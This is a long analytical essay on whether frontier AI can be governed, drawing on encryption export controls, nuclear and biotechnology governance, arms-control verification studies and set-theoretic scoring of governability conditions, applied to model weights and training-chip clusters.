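The pessimistic argument begins with the fact that a trained model is a file. In 1996 the National Research Council observed that a disk of encryption software looked like any other disk, that perfect copies cost very little, and that one copy taken abroad could produce an unlimited number of others. The same is true of a model's weights. Vermeer therefore warns against policies that depend heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights. The warning applies fully to open-weight models, but a company that keeps its weights private hasn't yet lost control of them.

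The next premise is that AI's uses are mostly civilian and profitable. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in June 2025, note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most geopolitically important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI is useful in almost every industry, so restricting it costs more and creates more opponents. The encryption controls came under the same pressure once banks, shops and hospitals needed secure connections. But profitable products can still be regulated, as medicines are, and Horowitz and Kahn also offer the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for AI. Commercial value is a much bigger obstacle to keeping a technology from people than to setting standards for those who sell it.

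Many actors also want AI, and many can build some version of it. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable machine learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Horowitz and Kahn argue that controlling the leading companies will change little if free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes.

They connect this to a difference in strategic value. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They take this as a reason not to copy non-proliferation, but it also makes partial control more worthwhile. Once a country has the bomb, most of the benefit of the delay is gone, but if AI's value rises gradually, keeping a rival a year behind matters for as long as the gap lasts. An older model may be good enough for writing spam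 but useless for finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

Finally, inspectors can't easily tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, conclude that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work, because AI is largely software and doesn't leave the detectable traces that bomb materials do. This argument is persuasive for finished models but less so for large training runs, which Afina and Lewis acknowledge can require heavy investment and supercomputers.

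The encryption controls had the same difficulty, because one program could protect a bank or a criminal gang. The government partly avoided it by judging the customer instead of the product, which is how banks got strong encryption that others could not. An AI company can similarly check who is using a model on its own servers, but nobody can do this for a model that people have downloaded.

A more recent version of the argument is that denying access backfires. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write that a deployed commercial model "is not enriched uranium", because customers build their businesses on it and look for alternatives when a government cuts them off. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in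 late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They also note that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open model the day after the US government restricted two American models in June 2026.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody develops a frontier model in a day, so the timing shows good marketing and is little evidence of what the restriction caused. OpenRouter's customers are also probably readier than most to change suppliers, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. But restrictions can help rival suppliers. By 1998 a presidential advisory committee had found that encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel were benefiting from American export limits.

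These writers are pessimistic about keeping others from getting the technology, but they all think AI can be governed in some ways. Klyman and Piliero want risk assessments before release and international limits on harmful uses, Afina and Lewis suggest oversight like that for medicines, and Graylin and Rosenwasser favor domestic regulation.

### How far the comparison holds

The most important difference between encryption and frontier AI is that strong encryption needed no scarce input. In Vermeer's comparison of technologies, nuclear technology has controllable physical assets and high barriers to competing, and encryption has neither. A foreign company could write a rival encryption product with a published standard and good programmers, but a company with a paper describing a frontier model would still need thousands of advanced chips to train one.

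The encryption record is therefore a poor guide to whether governments can control training, though a much better one to what happens after model weights leak. But Vermeer warns that physical controls may also fail if people can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. Both sides expect chip controls to weaken over time, so they disagree largely about how soon this will happen.

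Optimists can also count delay as a success, and on encryption they have a point, since officials wanted delay. But the value of a delay depends on whom it holds back. Intelligence agencies benefited whenever an ordinary foreign office sent its messages unencrypted, even if the most careful targets escaped surveillance. One of the main fears about AI is that a few determined people will misuse a powerful model, and the encryption controls failed to stop determined users. A delay that mostly held back casual users would therefore be worth much less for AI.

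The remaining reply is that companies can keep their best models on their own servers, so that people can use them without getting the weights. Nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it, whereas Anthropic withdrew two hosted models from all users in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to cut off foreigners. The Commerce Department claims that giving someone access to a model counts as an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a novel claim. If it stands, export law can apply to a model that never leaves its maker's computers.

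This is an advantage over the 1990s, but it lasts only until someone steals the weights or a competitor publishes a model that is nearly as good. Each time a government uses this advantage to cut off foreign customers, it also gives them a reason to buy elsewhere. The fear of losing such customers turned American companies against key escrow.

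## Scoring technologies: adding up conditions or requiring them all

Nuclear technology and encryption differ in so many ways that comparing only these two can't show which difference mattered. Some researchers therefore compare more technologies and score each on a list of conditions. Anyone who uses the scores to make a prediction about AI must then combine them, and how they do so can decide the verdict.

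### Four technologies in one table

Vermeer scores nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics. He chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
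| Dual use (civilian and military) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The internet gets a "no" for risk because its early developers foresaw little danger to human safety or national security, although they worried about privacy. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for dual use because Vermeer covers only laboratory research and the editing of human embryos, not biological weapons. These are one researcher's judgments, and each reduces decades of history to a word or two.

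Vermeer doesn't add up the scores or derive a rule from them. But anyone who uses such a table to predict whether governments can control AI relies on some rule, even an unstated one.

### From Asilomar to the first edited babies

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that modified microbes could spread and cause cancer in people. Many leading researchers stopped their experiments, and a small committee of scientists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain work. Paul Berg, one of the biologists involved, later wrote that all university and industrial laboratories observed the pause.

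About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. They agreed that the research should resume under specific restrictions, and US guidelines soon reflected these. Vermeer attributes this success to a small community of researchers who shared a fear and confined themselves to technical questions of safety.

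By 2013 biologists had a more precise editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, which could make heritable changes to human embryos. Scientists again called for a moratorium. In 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose embryos he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had broken Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. When some scientists then proposed a global moratorium, other leading scientists opposed it. The US National Academies and the World Health Organization set out conditions for clinical use instead of firmly recommending a pause.

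Vermeer counts 1975 as a success and 2018 as a failure. The second verdict seems harsh, since rules can mostly work even if someone breaks them once and goes to prison for it. But the contrast is useful because the physical side of the technology had changed little. Both kinds of research involve cell cultures or human subjects that authorities can oversee, so controllable assets can't explain why agreement came more easily in 1975. Vermeer points to the larger number of people involved by 2018, the greater commercial interest, and ethical questions that were harder to settle than safety questions. His table has no row for agreement about the risk, although it is central to his account.

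### What makes states want arms control, and what makes it work

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists many more cases, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful if states actually restrained themselves, and they explain the results by how desirable and how feasible control was.

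Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the threat to political order. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but the nuclear powers kept them because they give a decisive advantage, while most states gave up gas. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but rulers hurried to recruit crossbowmen anyway because the weapon let a barely trained commoner kill an armored knight.

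Feasibility depends on whether the rules are clear, whether armies can obey them in practice, whether states can tell if others comply, and how many states must agree. Early twentieth-century rules on submarines and bombing allowed attacks on some targets but not others, and they collapsed in wartime. Complete bans, such as the one on lasers designed to blind people permanently, have done better.

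Scharre and Lamberth say that control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible, but they give no formula. In places they let a strength make up for a weakness. The American-Soviet missile treaties, for instance, had complicated rules, but only two countries had to agree on them. Elsewhere they treat a condition as indispensable. If states hold back only because their rivals do, they need some way to see what the rivals are doing, even if they find the weapon horrifying.

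### Two rules that fit the same history

One way to combine scores is an additive checklist, which multiplies each condition's score by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. With scores *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> and weights *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub>, a technology counts as governable if

*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> ≥ *t*

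where *t* is the threshold. This rule allows compensation, because a high score on one condition can make up for a low score on another.

The alternative is to require every condition, which logicians call AND. The technology then gets its lowest score as its overall score:

min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>) ≥ *t*

Here nothing can compensate for a missing condition.

A small example with Vermeer's table shows how much this matters. The example leaves out dual use and scores "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "decreasing over time" as 0.5. It also assumes that nuclear technology and genetic engineering count as governed and that the internet and encryption don't, which is not one of Vermeer's findings. AI appears twice, once with the model's weights as the thing to control and once with the chips.

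| | Risk | Barriers | Assets | Total | Risk AND assets | Assumed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Pass | Governed |
| Genetic engineering | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Pass | Governed |
| Internet | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Fail | Not governed |
| Encryption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Fail | Not governed |
| AI, scored by its weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Fail | Unknown |
| AI, scored by its chips | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Pass | Unknown |

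A rule requiring a total score of at least 2 classifies all four historical cases correctly, and so does a rule requiring both risk and controllable assets. AI passes both rules if it is scored by its chips, but only the first if it is scored by its weights.

The dispute therefore depends on one score and the choice of rule. In this example, a pessimist has to show both that the weights are what matters and that nothing can make up for being unable to control them, while an optimist has to rebut only one of these claims.

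The rules give different results for AI because none of the four past technologies shares its combination of high risk, high barriers and a lack of controllable assets. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, so four technologies can't cover them all.

The pessimist can also challenge AI's score of 1 for barriers. That score reflects the cost of training a frontier model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model faces almost no barrier. If barriers are scored for downloading instead, AI's total is 1, the same as encryption's, and it fails both rules.

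### How easily the verdict flips

The additive rule's results depend on how much each condition counts. If controllable assets count double, nuclear technology gets 4, genetic engineering 3, the internet 2.5 and encryption 1, so a threshold of 3 still sorts the historical cases correctly. But AI scored by its model weights still gets 2, so it now fails.

Genetic engineering has controllable assets but low barriers, while AI model weights have high barriers but are hard to control. If barriers matter at least as much as assets, model weights score at least as high as genetic engineering, which counts as governed, so they must pass too. If assets matter more, model weights can fail. The four cases don't show which matters more.

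Returning dual use to the score creates another problem, because it could count for or against governability. Military uses give governments a stronger reason to act, but restrictions also limit civilian benefits. If dual use adds a point, genetic engineering ties with encryption at 2 and falls below the internet at 2.5, so no threshold separates the governed technologies from the others. If the point goes to technologies *without* dual use, nuclear technology and genetic engineering both get 3, and any threshold above 1.5 and up to 3 fits the history. AI scored by its weights gets 2, so it passes at thresholds up to 2 and fails at higher ones.

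The AND rule has no weights to adjust, but its results depend on which conditions it includes. Adding high barriers as a condition, for example, would exclude genetic engineering.

Both rules also depend on which cases count as governed, and it is unclear whether the internet does. Vermeer describes its governance as mostly successful. The US government paid for much of the early network, then deliberately left its standards to private bodies of engineers. One of these, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later refused a US request to change its protocols to make lawful government access to communications easier. The engineers' rules shaped how people built and used the internet, even though governments didn't write them.

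If the internet counts as governed, "risk AND controllable assets" no longer fits, because the internet scored 0 on risk. Two rules that do fit are "controllable assets" alone and a total of at least 1.5. AI's weights still reach that total but fail the "controllable assets" rule. If the internet instead counts as ungoverned, and genetic engineering also counts as a failure because of the births of 2018, nuclear technology is the only success left. When the conditions are weighted equally, the threshold for the total must then be above 2, which AI's weights don't reach. An AND rule must now include high barriers but can leave out controllable assets. "Risk AND high barriers" is enough to single out nuclear technology among the past cases, and AI's weights pass that rule.

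### When nothing can make up for a missing condition

Adding up scores makes sense when the conditions help in similar ways. For example, a treaty is easier to negotiate if it has few members or simple rules, so simpler rules can make up for a larger membership. If each condition contributes something the others can't, it makes sense to require them all.

In *Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets*, Goertz and Mahoney (2004) mention a well-known theory of this second kind, in which a state acts abroad only if it has both the opportunity and the willingness. This is probably the best argument for "risk AND controllable assets". A serious risk makes governments willing to act, but they also need an asset they can control, and greater fear doesn't make an asset such as a computer file any easier to count.

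But an opportunity can come from more than one source. Goertz and Mahoney illustrate this with Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities share common resources. In their simplified version of her theory, lasting institutions need both monitoring and penalties, but members can do the monitoring themselves or pay someone else to do it. The theory requires every condition at the top level and allows substitutes at the level below. Critics who miss this structure may think they have refuted a theory when they have only ruled out one way of meeting a condition. For instance, showing that radiation detectors can't find smuggled chips rules out only one method of monitoring.

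A rule with the same structure, "Risk AND (controllable assets OR high barriers)", also sorts Vermeer's four cases correctly, as many other rules would, but it changes the result for AI. AI meets its conditions even when the asset scored is its model weights. The rule has a plausible rationale, because high barriers leave a few large developers for governments to regulate. An analyst can therefore insist on necessary conditions and still be optimistic about governing AI.

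Vermeer would probably object to this substitution. He thinks tools for protecting intangible things, such as secrecy rules and intellectual property law, are often necessary but rarely sufficient. This objection, like his warning about controlling weights, is strongest once the weights are public.

### Measuring whether a condition is necessary

The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis to study conditions in combination. Researchers list the combinations of conditions that occur in their cases and look for those that lead to the same outcome, of which there may be several. TASO's briefing *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* adds that one cause can have different effects depending on what accompanies it. A plain weighted sum can't capture this, because each condition adds the same amount whatever the others are.

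Two measures from Ragin (2006), in *Set Relations in Social Research*, help to test a supposedly necessary condition. Consistency is the share of successful cases that had the condition. Coverage is the share of cases with the condition that succeeded. For scores *x* on the condition and *y* on the outcome, the formulas are:

consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y*

coverage = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

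In the worked example, both governed technologies had controllable assets, so consistency is 100%. Three technologies had such assets and two of them were governed, so coverage is 67%. Risk has the same consistency and coverage. Consistency for high barriers is only 50% because genetic engineering was governed without them, so on these codings high barriers are not necessary.

However, a perfect score from two successes is very weak evidence. Ragin warns that even three out of three may be a coincidence, and says most social scientists would find 17 out of 20 more convincing.

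Coverage helps identify conditions that are necessary but uninformative. Nearly all heroin addicts once drank milk, as Ragin notes, but so did nearly everyone else. The existence of governments would be a similarly uninformative condition for governing AI.

### Looking for counterexamples

A claim that a condition is necessary is easier to refute than a claim that it helps. *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online guide to necessary condition analysis, recommends asking whether anyone can think of a case where the outcome occurred without the condition. If such cases are common, the condition isn't necessary.

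Controllable assets fail this test, at least as a condition for every kind of governance. In 1899 states banned bullets that expand inside the body. Police and civilians still use them routinely, so no one controls the supply, but Scharre and Lamberth judge that the ban limited their use on the battlefield. Controlling a physical asset may be necessary to decide who can have a technology, but armies can sometimes agree not to use a weapon that anyone can buy.

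Verification is a harder case. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, call it "essential" after studying five international security arrangements. A main example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the treaty until defectors exposed the program. But Scharre and Lamberth rate the same treaty "generally successful, with some exceptions". The treaty supports the claim that verification is necessary on the harsher view of Wasil and colleagues, but is a counterexample to it on Scharre and Lamberth's rating.

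The harsher view seems closer to the truth, because the treaty bans developing these weapons and a superpower kept developing them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a better counterexample. It banned the use of gas in war without any inspections, and armies largely obeyed it on the battlefields of the Second World War. They feared retaliation in kind, and an army attacked with gas would know it without inspectors.

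Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states need to be able to observe one another's compliance, whether through formal inspections or by other means. *Chapter 2 Theory* makes a similar point about apple pie, which needs apples but not specifically green or red ones. Broadening a condition in this way can rescue it from counterexamples, but it also makes the condition less informative. If any satellite photograph or tip from a spy counts as verification, nearly every agreement will have had some, and the condition is hardly more informative than the one about milk.

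Even the broad version is demanding for AI. A missile guided by AI can look the same as one without it, and a state could install forbidden software as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest controlling things that outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms of AI-guided drones could ban all small armed drones or restrict the chips.

A shared perception of risk is another candidate for a required condition. Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the danger, and he notes that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause ignored it. But some controls have worked without such agreement between those who imposed them and those subject to them. Scharre and Lamberth describe several export-control groups as security cartels, whose members own certain weapons and limit sales to others to keep their advantage. One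 of these groups has had some success in slowing the spread of missiles, even without persuading would-be buyers that missiles are too dangerous to own. In seventeenth-century Japan, the government controlled nearly all orders for guns and paid gunsmiths whether or not they made any. Guns remained marginal there for about 250 years.

These cases suggest a narrower condition, that the people whose cooperation a rule needs must want the rule, whatever their reasons. Whether AI meets this condition depends on the rule. Withholding chips from a rival requires agreement among the few countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. A treaty limiting American and Chinese training runs would require both governments to want the limit.

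Researchers should also measure agreement before they know how a case turned out, because otherwise they may be tempted to infer consensus from success. The pause on recombinant DNA meets this standard because the biologists announced their fears before anyone knew whether laboratories would comply.

Other obstacles slow agreement but don't rule it out. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue that countries struggle to build central institutions for a new technology when a few of them have much more at stake, or when some governments or companies know much more than others. They think both are true of AI. But the stakes were also very unequal when states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nearly every country eventually joined. Unequal stakes therefore belong in a weighted sum, where other favourable conditions can offset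 them.

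## How conditions combine: a study of 24 military technologies

A state that limits its weapons usually wants proof that its rival is doing the same. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also see how best to attack it. Whether inspections help an agreement therefore depends on what else they expose. Two studies in political science use this kind of interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on another, to explain much of the record of arms control.

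### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two states would run an expensive arms race when they could in principle negotiate the same result without paying for the weapons. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it.

In their model, two states divide something they both want. One of them might secretly arm so that it can demand a larger share later. Its rival can offer a better share now in return for restraint, or it can attack or build weapons of its own. The state that might arm also decides whether to admit inspectors or leave its rival to rely on spies and satellites.

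The state will keep its promise if cheating is likely enough to cost it the reward. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

*w*[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)]*V* ≥ *wpG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that one round of secret arming produces the new weapon, and *d* is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *V* is the largest reward the rival can offer, which equals the two sides' combined savings from the deal. *G* is the value of having the weapon compared with getting caught, *k* is the cost of arming, and *w* is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, given that a finished weapon is always discovered.

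Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1, *G* is 5, *k* is 0.2, *w* is 0.9 and *V* is 1.05. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.2, or 0.25, and the promise holds if *d* is at least about 18%. The rival can therefore deter cheating even if it misses most attempts in any one round. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, some imperfect level of inspection will always support a deal.

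Real inspections reveal more than that. Each increase in openness also gives the rival information it could use in a war, and past some point the rival would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal. A deal that needs inspectors therefore requires a level of openness high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. If no such level exists, the deal fails even though both sides would gain from it.

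### Iraq, battleships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test this on three very different periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under international inspection. It had suspended the programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and guarding Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was encouraging attempts to overthrow him, so the access that could have cleared Iraq might also have helped to remove Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman reject a common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was still armed, because research by Gregory Koblentz found no evidence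 for it.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Factories for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, both to its possible enemies and to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection.

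The last test comes from the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials then realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen inside sensitive American factories. The Americans later suggested access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would recognize a banned missile as it left without revealing details of the permitted ones. The sensor had to be fairly precise, because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military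 secrets, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but the figure doesn't measure these settings' share of failed negotiations, and Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, not at random.

### Two questions about each technology

The trade-off is severe for some weapons and mild for others. To find out why, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined all 24 technologies they could identify that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, in the modern era. Five of these changed so much over time that they counted each as two episodes in *Dual Use Deception*, which makes 29 episodes in all.

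They rated each episode on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on how the technology looks, how it is made, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. A warship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but the nerve agent sarin and the industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear liquids. When distinguishability is low, a state has to inspect more closely to detect cheating.

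Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the economy. Inspectors checking a widely used technology are likely to see other things the host wants to hide, so high integration makes inspection more dangerous for the host. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the dead zone, because states need intrusive inspections in these cases but find them too dangerous to allow.

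| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | Limits on both |
| High | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery, explosives | Limits on all, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
| Low | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early biotechnology, hypersonic vehicles | Limits on three |
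| Low | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Limits on one, without verification |

The results column uses a generous standard. The ban on antipersonnel landmines counts as a limit on conventional explosives, although armies still use explosives widely. The 1925 ban on using poison gas and germ weapons counts as a limit on early biotechnology, although states could still produce the germs. The table therefore shows where states agreed on some restriction, even if it fell far short of controlling the technology.

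### Why wide use matters more for some technologies

Wide use alone did little to hinder arms control. Ships and aircraft have many military and civilian uses, but states still limited the military versions because outsiders could recognize them. For eight kinds of weapon in this group, states relied on their own intelligence services and avoided inspections. For others, they restricted where inspectors could go. The agreement that halted the Korean War, for instance, let inspectors count weapons only at certain ports of entry.

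Low distinguishability didn't always prevent arms control either. Outsiders can't judge the purpose of a uranium enrichment plant from a distance. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and inspectors who account for nuclear material learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concern about other military secrets and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

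The combination of being hard to distinguish and having wide uses made technologies difficult to limit. Among technologies that were hard to distinguish, states limited three of the six with narrow uses but only one of the five with wide uses. Five episodes are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the pattern fits the mechanism.

A simple checklist could reproduce most of these results, since a technology with at least one of the two advantages usually had some limits. But it wouldn't explain why the advantages help. Narrow use makes inspections tolerable, which matters most when states need them.

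### The same ratings, opposite treaties

Chemical technology and modern biotechnology are difficult cases for this explanation because they have identical ratings but very different treaties. Military uses of both are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, armed forces make little use of either as a weapon, and both are used throughout civilian industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has one of the most intrusive inspection systems in arms control, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system.

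Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to what each industry had to hide. Chemical manufacturers were used to government inspectors, and their processes were old enough to contain few valuable secrets. The manufacturers helped negotiators write rules for "managed access", which let a plant lock away its data and cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter. Biotechnology companies had new discoveries to protect, and they opposed inspections when governments later tried to add them to the biological treaty, an attempt that failed in the early 2000s.

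The 1972 treaty banning germ weapons came about partly because the United States misjudged the Soviet Union. The United States saw little military use for these weapons, had already decided to end its own program, and thought the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat. If it had known how much the Soviet Union would invest in them, it might never have accepted a treaty without inspections.

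This account is plausible, but it draws on how the negotiations went. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology outside the dead zone and biotechnology inside it after judging whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each case. The ratings alone could justify putting both inside, which would give the dead zone six technologies and two agreements, or both outside, which would leave it with four technologies and no agreements. An analyst who already knows which treaty has inspectors may find it hard to make this choice independently of the outcome.

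The comparison also suggests a condition missing from the two ratings, which is how much an industry's secrets are still worth. Frontier AI is closer to biotechnology than to chemical manufacturing here, because its developers compete through methods they don't publish. But the managed-access rules are somewhat encouraging, because they protected secrets in an industry with thousands of sites.

### Verdicts that expired

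A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both programs, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known surface pads. The negotiators of the first SALT agreements therefore no longer needed inspectors to distinguish missiles from space rockets.

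The two studies disagree about why this later effort succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets, because American intelligence had already located the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962 but couldn't tell their military purposes from their civilian ones. Satellites and rockets changed in the same years, so comparing the two negotiations can't show which change made the difference. The answer matters for AI. If it was the satellites, engineers might make an agreement possible by inventing better monitoring tools. If it was the rockets, military and civilian AI may have to become visibly different first.

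Space technology, by contrast, became harder to control. Satellites had few uses in the 1960s, and American analysts expected to notice if the Soviet Union put a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned such weapons without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators asked for a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Three sets of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

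These failures are some of the best evidence in the study because the same two governments signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Hostility between them therefore can't fully explain why they didn't reach an agreement on anti-satellite weapons, although one side may also have valued those weapons more.

An agreement can outlive the conditions that made it possible. The Outer Space Treaty is still in force, though states would probably find it much harder to negotiate today. That is a reason to act while a technology's military and civilian uses are still easy to tell apart. Space rockets may also be getting harder to distinguish from missiles again. Iran has launched a satellite from a mobile launcher and tested a solid-fuel space rocket, and both features are typical of missiles.

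Political conditions also change. Vaynman (2026) argues that leadership transitions or domestic unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while states that expected deception may risk one with intensive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters, all else being equal, so agreement in their dead zone is likely to be difficult but not necessarily impossible.

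### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would need to see inside it. But armies and companies are building AI into many other systems, and the same access could reveal weaknesses in all of them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of what they possess. Others could then observe the effects of a violation without inspecting any software, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

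Their forecast is persuasive for AI in weapons, and military and civilian AI have grown closer since they made it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) proposed comparing improvements in military ability with the improvements in civilian models that lead to them. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, thought the ratio was still low because armed forces had barely begun to use such models. By June 2026, the defense contractors Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin had formed partnerships with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta to put advanced models into military tools, according to Help Net Security.

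The forecast is less convincing for the large clusters of chips that developers use to train frontier models. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors because these can't be weapons by themselves. In an appendix, they give semiconductors and high-performance computers quick ratings that would place both in the dead zone, but they warn that including such technologies would make their theory look stronger than it is. States had little reason to limit most of these technologies, so the absence of treaties is weak evidence about whether treaties could work. A rating for all semiconductors is also a poor guide to whether states could agree on a rule for a few very large installations.

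More important, a rule on training need not separate military from civilian uses. States could be required to declare every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman raise a similar possibility for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles. Spies might have been able to check compliance with a total ban, but countries would have had to give up their civilian vehicles too. A strict cap on AI training would also restrict civilian development, whereas a duty to declare large runs would burden civilian developers much less.

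Such a rule would solve only part of the problem, because inspectors could still see too much. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might learn how fast the country can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Training clusters therefore resemble warships and aircraft more than cyber weapons, since outsiders can find them but their owners don't want to open them to inspection. States managed this problem in the past with intelligence and restricted inspections. The comparison is limited because satellites can't show what a data center is computing, whereas a spy could see how big a battleship was.

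### Making military AI easier to recognize

Hickey assesses distinguishability separately for each stage of AI development. He rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, computing power as somewhat easier and weapons hardware as the easiest. Models become harder to classify as they become more general, because abilities such as long-term planning are useful to both businesses and armies.

He illustrates the value of narrow technology with Aegis, an American missile-defense system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis because it could do little against Russian missiles. Its limits made it easier to believe the American claim that it was aimed at Iran. A general AI model would not reassure a rival in the same way, since a model that can track medium-range missiles might also learn to track longer-range ones.

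Hickey's most practical suggestion, close to one from Scharre and Lamberth, is to limit the weapons that carry AI, such as missiles, and leave general models alone. This would preserve most of AI's civilian value but would do nothing about AI that helps plan campaigns or attack computer networks.

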